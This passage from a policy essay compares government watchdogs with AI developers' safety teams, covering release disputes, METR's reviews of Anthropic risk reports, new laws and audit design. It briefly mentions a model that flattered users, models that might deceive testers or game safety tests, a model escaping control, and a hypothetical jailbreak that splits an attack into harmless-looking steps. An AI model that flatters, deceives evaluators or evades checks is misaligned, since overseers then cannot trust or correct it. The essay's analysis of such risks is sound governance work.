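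Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research, though it acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. The argument may well be true, but every developer can make it about the others. Anthropic can still choose to pause, but its safety staff can no longer point to a rule that requires a pause and must persuade the executives each time.

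The rewrite added some duties. Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals and not "hard commitments". For its most capable models, it plans to have at least one outside expert review the risk report. It also promises to "resource and complete" ambitious security projects, though the policy doesn't specify a budget or an amount of computing power for them.

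### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind relies on committees inside the company. Its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Once a model reaches one, its developers must write a safety case to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a governance body must approve it before general release. In 2025 DeepMind named its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council among these bodies. That September it extended the reviews to some large-scale uses of models within Google, where a model can do damage before customers have access to it.

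DeepMind publishes a lot of safety research, but its managers can hold papers back. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month delay for some papers on generative AI. Current and former staff told the newspaper that it had become harder to publish papers that reflected badly on Google's Gemini models. A safety researcher whose paper is held back loses the main way of reaching an outside audience.

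At Meta, senior executives decide whether to release models. Under the framework it published in February 2025, the company rates the risk of its own models. It would stop developing a model it rated a "critical" risk, and would not release one it rated "high" until it had reduced the risk.

### Releases that went ahead and releases that waited

Most of what the public knows about disputes over releases concerns OpenAI. In late 2022 its partner Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the approval of a safety board that the two companies had set up to review such releases. Kokotajlo told The New York Times about the test in 2024. Microsoft denied his account, then confirmed it.

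The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had about a week in May 2024 to test a new model, GPT-4o. Some of them told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with bad ideas. Some expert testers had thought the model's behavior seemed slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the standard tests looked fine and users in a trial liked the update. The company withdrew it within days, wrote that releasing it had been the wrong decision, and promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when the test scores were good. The testers gained this influence only after the failure became public, much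 as Homeland Security's civil rights office did after the bulletin on right-wing extremism.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report and published a short one about three weeks later. Sixty British legislators accused Google of breaking a promise it made at an international summit in Seoul.

Companies have delayed or restricted releases too. In July 2025 Altman postponed the release of a model that anyone could download, saying that OpenAI needed more time for safety tests and could not take the model back once it was out. OpenAI released it in August. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected organizations because it was so good at finding security flaws in software.

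Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later listed the Mythos delay among steps that had cost the company money. He was replying to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, who had criticized Anthropic for abandoning its commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed that the steps on Amodei's list were costly, but thought other considerations had compelled Anthropic to take several of them.

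It is hard to tell how much the safety teams influenced these delays. Altman and Amodei may have wanted to wait anyway, and the companies rarely reveal who first asked for a delay. The releases that went ahead are better evidence of the teams' influence, because staff objections or a missing approval are on record.

### What METR saw that the public did not

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has read nonpublic parts of Anthropic's risk assessments. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section of the company's February report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its own staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence, including METR's own tests, had appeared since.

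Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August and covered February to July. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, says the company also disclosed an eleven-month gap, which nobody had noticed earlier, in the software that screens for help with chemical and biological weapons. The NSA's alert list broke the rules for even longer before anyone noticed.

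Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, after reading the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

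The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

For this review, METR relied on a document written by Anthropic, much like an auditor who receives extracts. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions. Anthropic gave up some control by letting METR publish the criticism "far from adequate", though it kept the right to refuse.

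Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the review, had already announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, which is much closer to direct access. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

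The first results came in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least knew that they were taking the conclusions partly on trust.

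One of the hidden details concerned a threshold in Anthropic's policy, which treats AI progress at double the normal pace as a warning sign that calls for stronger safeguards if automated research is a plausible cause. The company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

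METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public statement was defensible, since the figure of 1.97 was below two, but it concealed how close to two the figure was and how uncertain. Readers would need to know both to judge whether stronger safeguards were due.

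Other developers have given METR access for shorter periods. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. The study produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains commitments on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism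 and police yourselves."

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published deadlines agreed with the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the list:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
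- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same date, each will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review whether it is complying.

The first deadline changes little at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which have had safety teams for years. The auditors could matter more, but Stan points out that they have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also face no legal penalty for missing a deadline.

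### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish and follow a safety framework, and to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act is similar. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice sets out one way to comply.

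| | California | New York | EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
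| Protection for staff who report dangers | In the act itself | Only under general labor law | Under the EU's whistleblower directive |

California can fine a company for breaking its own published framework, which gives developers a reason to promise less. Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" for legal purposes and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Calvin complained that the legal document contains no binding rules on the company's internal use of models. Amodei again replied that the company needed flexibility.

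In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees promise never to criticize it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. A California act now forbids retaliation against employees who work on serious safety risks and warn their managers, the attorney general or federal authorities of a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. The act also requires large developers to offer an anonymous channel for such warnings and brief their directors on them every quarter. It does not protect leaks to the press, though most of the disputes at OpenAI became public that way.

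The EU has done the most to provide the other powers that safety teams lack. Companies that sign its AI code of practice agree to give the people who manage serious risks enough staff, money and computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused, though the AI Act still applies to it. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, a power similar to the one the EDPS has over Europol.

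The American state laws may not last. Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that would override significant parts of them. Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than no federal law, because it would displace so much state law.

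## What the watchdog record suggests for the design of AI safety teams

California and the EU now require large AI developers to manage the most serious risks from their models, but each company still makes most decisions about how its safety team works. The company decides who can remove the team's head, how much money and computing power the team gets, what information it can see, when it reviews a model, whether it can delay a release and where it can take objections. The seven cases offer some evidence on each of these decisions, including the drawbacks of stronger protections.

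### Who controls the team's head and its budget

President Trump dismissed seventeen inspectors general in one day without the notice the law requires, and the judge who found this unlawful did not reinstate them. Frontex's data protection officer was harder to remove, because the agency needed an outside regulator's consent to dismiss her early. An AI developer could similarly protect the person who audits its safety work by letting only its independent directors, or an outside trust, appoint and remove that person.

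The drawback of protecting officials from dismissal is that a bad one may stay in office. Joseph Cuffari stayed on as Homeland Security's inspector general after a panel found that he had committed substantial misconduct. Executives may also confide less in someone they did not choose. Frontex's director could not easily dismiss his data protection officer, but he gave much of her work to other staff.

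A safety team's budget has to cover computing power, which OpenAI promised its Superalignment team as a fixed amount. If a company's computing power doubled every year, a fixed amount equal to a fifth of the total would be only a twentieth of the total two years later. Promising a share of whatever the company has at the time would be safer, as would showing the directors each quarter how much the team requested and how much it received. The President's budget already has to show both figures for each inspector general.

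A fixed share can leave expensive chips idle when the team has no experiment ready. The directors would probably have to keep the figures to themselves, since Anthropic treats information about computing power as commercially sensitive.

### What the team can see

The NSA's alert list and the FBI's "participants" filter went unnoticed for years because reviewers relied on descriptions and logs of the software instead of watching it work. A safety team should therefore have its own accounts on models that are still in training, and should see raw test results and records of how employees use the models. The company must also pay to keep those records. Homeland Security's auditors lost evidence about disaster relief because the department let a system's funding run out.

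More accounts give thieves more ways to steal a model and employees more ways to leak how the company trained it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests partial remedies such as tiers of access, secure "clean rooms" and time limits. The company should also log the team's own searches, since authorized users sometimes abuse such systems, as when the border agency employee tracked coworkers' phones.

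### When the team reviews a model

The West Midlands ethics committee reviewed the violence tool before any officer had used it, when it was still easy to drop. But the committee did not find the coding error, and many of the FBI's improper searches came from habits that developed only once many employees were using the system. A developer needs to review a model before launch and again once there is evidence of how people use it. The first review should come before the company's own staff use the model widely, because a model can do damage inside the company too.

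All this takes time. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a company that audited once a year would release about three between audits. They also warn that thorough testing may be infeasible when developers are changing a model rapidly before release. A company could save its full reviews for models with new dangerous abilities and give small updates a shorter check. That would also be risky, because the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users was only an update.

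### A hold that expires

Judge Reggie Walton could have ended the NSA's collection of telephone records in 2009, but he let it continue because officials told him it was vital. A safety team with the power to block a release permanently would face similar pressure with much less authority than a judge, and might never use that power. A short delay is easier to impose. For example, the team could delay a release for ten days without anyone's permission, after which only the independent directors could extend the delay.

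The chief executive could end the hold early, but only by sending signed, written reasons to the directors and a regulator. Homeland Security's Secretary has a similar duty when stopping an inspector general's inquiry. The department avoided that duty by refusing records informally, so Congress received no notice. A company's rule should therefore treat an access request left unanswered for several days as an override and require the same report.

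Holds would delay safe models as well as dangerous ones. Engineers may also stop sharing early doubts with a team that can postpone their launch.

### Where the team can take an objection

The Justice Department lawyers who checked the FBI's searches reported violations to a court that could refuse to renew the program. Homeland Security's civil rights office had to clear its reports with the department it was criticizing. The lawyers' position is the better model for a safety team. The team's reports should reach the directors unedited, and the team should be able to go to a regulator if the company overrides a hold or leaves a serious recommendation undone for too long.

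Trade secrets make it harder to report to the public. After Anthropic redacted parts of the November assessment of its research speed, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An internal team could publish a similar table, although METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing the secret.

Employees may put less in writing if they know that a regulator may read their memos. A developer's lawyers might encourage this in California, where the state can fine the company for breaking its own published framework.

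### Why advising and auditing may need separate teams

FBI lawyers knew about the bureau's exigent letters for nearly two years and kept suggesting ways to fix the practice. The inspector general, who had given none of that advice, exposed the practice, and the FBI banned it. An adviser has to join a project early, earn the engineers' trust and accept compromises. If the same person later audits the project, they have a reason not to find that a safeguard they helped design has failed.

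Many companies already separate the two jobs. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies to AI developers a scheme that became popular in finance after the crisis of 2007 and 2008. The first line is the researchers and product managers, who build the models and are responsible for the risks. The second line is the specialists in risk, law and compliance, who help the first line and challenge it. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and tells the directors whether the first two lines are doing their jobs. In the exigent letters affair, the FBI's agents corresponded to the first line, its lawyers to the second, and the inspector general to the third.

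In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, went on to argue for the auditors in particular. He points out that most directors work part-time and know only what executives tell them. A chief risk officer tells them how dangerous a model is, and the head of internal audit tells them how far to trust that assessment.

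Schuett's auditors would examine the company's tests for four weaknesses:

- The company may not have tested for some dangerous abilities at all.
- Results from a laboratory may not predict what happens in ordinary use.
- The people who ran the tests may also have built the model, and may play down a worrying result.
- A model may at some point be able to deceive its testers and only appear to behave well.

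The auditors would also attend meetings and read documents to learn whether staff were really following the company's safety framework or only meeting its formal requirements. Employees could bring them warnings in confidence. When Schuett wrote, none of the leading developers seemed to have such a team. Companies that sign the EU's AI code of practice must now assign someone to assess whether their risk management works and report the results to the board, but the code lets each company decide how to structure that work.

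There is little evidence that the three lines scheme reduces risk. Schuett found no high-quality study of the question, although 75 percent of the internal auditors in a 2015 survey who knew the scheme said their organization followed it. There is slightly more evidence for internal audit on its own. A survey covering 37 multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units, but they may have been wrong.

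Critics say the advisers are too close to the people making the profits, and that each line may leave a problem for another to catch. Advisers may also not realize that they see only what the builders choose to show them, as happened to the FBI's reviewers. Schuett accepts that executives can capture auditors informally and that few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. He thinks developers will eventually need regulation because they should not "grade their own homework".

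According to Gomez and colleagues, the auditors could examine the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), and governance, meaning who can approve or override a release. Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Governance audits cost the least and stay valid longest.

A company that pays only for governance audits, the cheaper kind, could miss violations of its own rules. The NSA's written rules on searching telephone records were strict throughout the years when its alert list broke them every day, so a governance audit alone would probably have found nothing wrong. Gomez and colleagues favor a mixed team, with a head of audit inside the company and specialists from outside.

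### Evaluators who work inside the labs

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every leading AI developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that such evaluators could observe a model during training and speak directly to staff.

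In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace AI development generally. A newsletter post, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes the details:

- Developers would have to assess each leading model when they began training it or using it internally.
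- Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test models for biological, cyber and national security risks, and for loss of control.
- The government could block a training run as well as a release, following a defined procedure.
- Embedded evaluators would work like bank supervisors, who station examiners inside the banks.
- An agency would stop models that passed a threshold of ability without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power.

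Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own call for shared limits on AI's abilities. According to Parekh, their proposal included no role for government, no waiting period and no means of enforcement.

Amodei's plan would combine direct access with a government's power to stop a model, and none of the American watchdogs had both. But a new federal agency could have the same weakness as the old ones, because after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the President could probably dismiss its head at will. A President who wanted faster progress could then appoint someone who never blocked anything.

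*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too close to the company, too small, and present only as long as Anthropic allows it. The post appeared in September, before METR's team moved into Anthropic's offices. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money.

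The complaint about size is the weakest of these. Six evaluators in a company of, say, 3,000 people would be one for every 500 employees. Homeland Security's inspector general has one staff member for every 340 employees, and that did not get the office access to the department's databases. The complaint about permission is much stronger. ICE cut off the inspector general's auditors after about ten years of access, even though the office had a legal right to the records, and METR has only an agreement. The law that Amodei proposed in November would address this complaint if Congress passed it.

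The agreement protects METR's right to publish. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can redact the evidence.

Funding is a further problem. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of evaluation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic is paying for the work while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. It also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

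Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a good reason not to let Amodei write the rules alone, though his November outline gives the final say to government.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might escape human control, and that a model may do well on a test of its behavior because training taught it to game such tests. Making evaluators independent and well funded would not solve this problem. Auditors of the FBI's searches could compare each one with a legal standard and count the failures, but evaluators of AI models have no such standard. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish their evidence so that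 other researchers can debate it. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

### A hypothetical release, run twice

In a hypothetical example, a developer plans to release a model on June 15 that is very good at finding flaws in software. The product group has tested it with 400 single requests for help with a cyberattack, and it refused 392 of them, or 98 percent. If a user splits an attack into many harmless-looking steps, the model helps about a third of the time, but nobody at the company knows this yet.

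Suppose first that the safety team only advises and works from extracts. On June 1 it receives the 98 percent figure and twenty conversations selected by the product group. One member suspects that multi-step attacks might work and asks to try them. The product group replies that its engineers are busy and sends ten more conversations.

The safety team drafts a memo recommending a delay, but after talking with the product group it recommends closer monitoring after launch instead. The chief executive weighs a measured result against one person's suspicion and releases the model on time. The directors hear that the safety team reviewed it. In July outside researchers publish the method, and criminals start using it.

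Now suppose that the team has direct access, the power to place a ten-day hold and a duty to report overrides. The same member has the same suspicion and tries 60 multi-step attacks. The model helps with 21 of them, or 35 percent. On June 10 the team places a hold, and the engineers build a filter that examines whole conversations instead of single requests. In a repeat of the test, 3 of the 60 attacks succeed.

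The team wants another week, because with so few attempts the true rate could be as high as 14 percent. The chief executive disagrees because a rival has just released a similar model, and overrides the hold on June 18. The directors and the regulator receive the written reasons for the override. The directors question both sides and allow a release to 200 business customers while testing continues.

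The employees are equally able in both versions. Direct access let them replace a suspicion with a number that the chief executive had to respond to, and the hold gave the engineers time to build the filter. The report brought in the directors, who chose a compromise that neither side had proposed.

The stronger team would still have missed the problem if nobody had thought of multi-step attacks. If free software could already carry out the same attacks, the company would have lost sales to its rival for almost no gain in safety. The directors might also have backed the chief executive, as Frontex's board backed its managers.

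### Where companies differ from security agencies

Between them, Congress and the surveillance court approved the security agencies' budgets and renewed their surveillance powers, and this control accounts for much of what the watchdogs achieved. No legislature approves an AI developer's yearly budget or has to renew its right to train models. A safety team still needs someone powerful to appeal to, but the company or the law has to create that role. At OpenAI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware partly fill it, and the European Commission can restrict a model in the EU. Elsewhere, the team may be able to appeal only to the company's directors.

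Competition makes some of the rules harder for AI developers to adopt. A developer that holds back a model might lose customers to a rival, a risk the NSA did not face when a judge restricted its searches. Direct access and unedited reports to the directors carry little of this risk, so a company can adopt them alone. Long holds are easier to sustain if rivals face them too. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without the government's support.

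A company can also dissolve its safety team whenever it likes. Homeland Security at least had to keep its civil rights office in existence because Congress had created it, while OpenAI closed its Superalignment team after ten months. Protecting the team's head is therefore worth less in a company than in an agency. It may work better to bar the release of any model until an independent auditor has signed a report on it. A company that dissolved its audit team would then be unable to release anything. The rule would have to be in a law, or in an agreement that the company cannot change alone, because an organization can abandon rules it wrote itself, as Homeland Security did with its privacy rules when it approved its face recognition app.

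Inspectors general do not earn more when a surveillance program goes ahead. Safety staff who own shares in their company may lose money if it postpones a launch, especially when it is about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic thinks outside evaluators should own no shares in a company they assess, and a developer could apply this to its internal auditors by paying them in cash. The developer would have to pay them well, since jobs on other teams could come with shares that might become very valuable.

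Owning shares can also make people cautious. Schuett points out that Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after Google's Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. But shareholders mainly fear losses to the company, and most victims of serious misuse would be other people.

Homeland Security's civil rights staff did not carry out laptop searches themselves, but safety researchers at AI developers help build the product. They train models to refuse dangerous requests and design the filters that catch the rest. Separate auditors are therefore more important for developers than for agencies. The researchers should still help with the audits because they understand the models best, but someone else should write the conclusions.

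The difference in harms affects the lessons about timing most. The surveillance programs intruded on people's privacy for years, and courts and legislators could still narrow them afterward or order agencies to delete data. The FBI needed several years of audits and software changes to reduce its improper searches. Correcting problems gradually can work for an AI model's everyday faults, such as flattery or wrong answers, but it is a poor way to prevent a catastrophe, because one misuse of a model could kill many people, and nobody can recall a model that the public has downloaded. For the most dangerous abilities, developers need to do more of their checking before anyone uses the model, even though the West Midlands committee and the Frontex officer had limited success with early reviews.

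Auditors of an AI model also have less evidence to work with. PCLOB could examine what the telephone records had contributed to each of twelve past cases. A safety team that warns of a catastrophe has no earlier catastrophe of that kind to examine, so it has to argue from test results and forecasts. Even with full access, the team and the chief executive may reasonably disagree about the same evidence.
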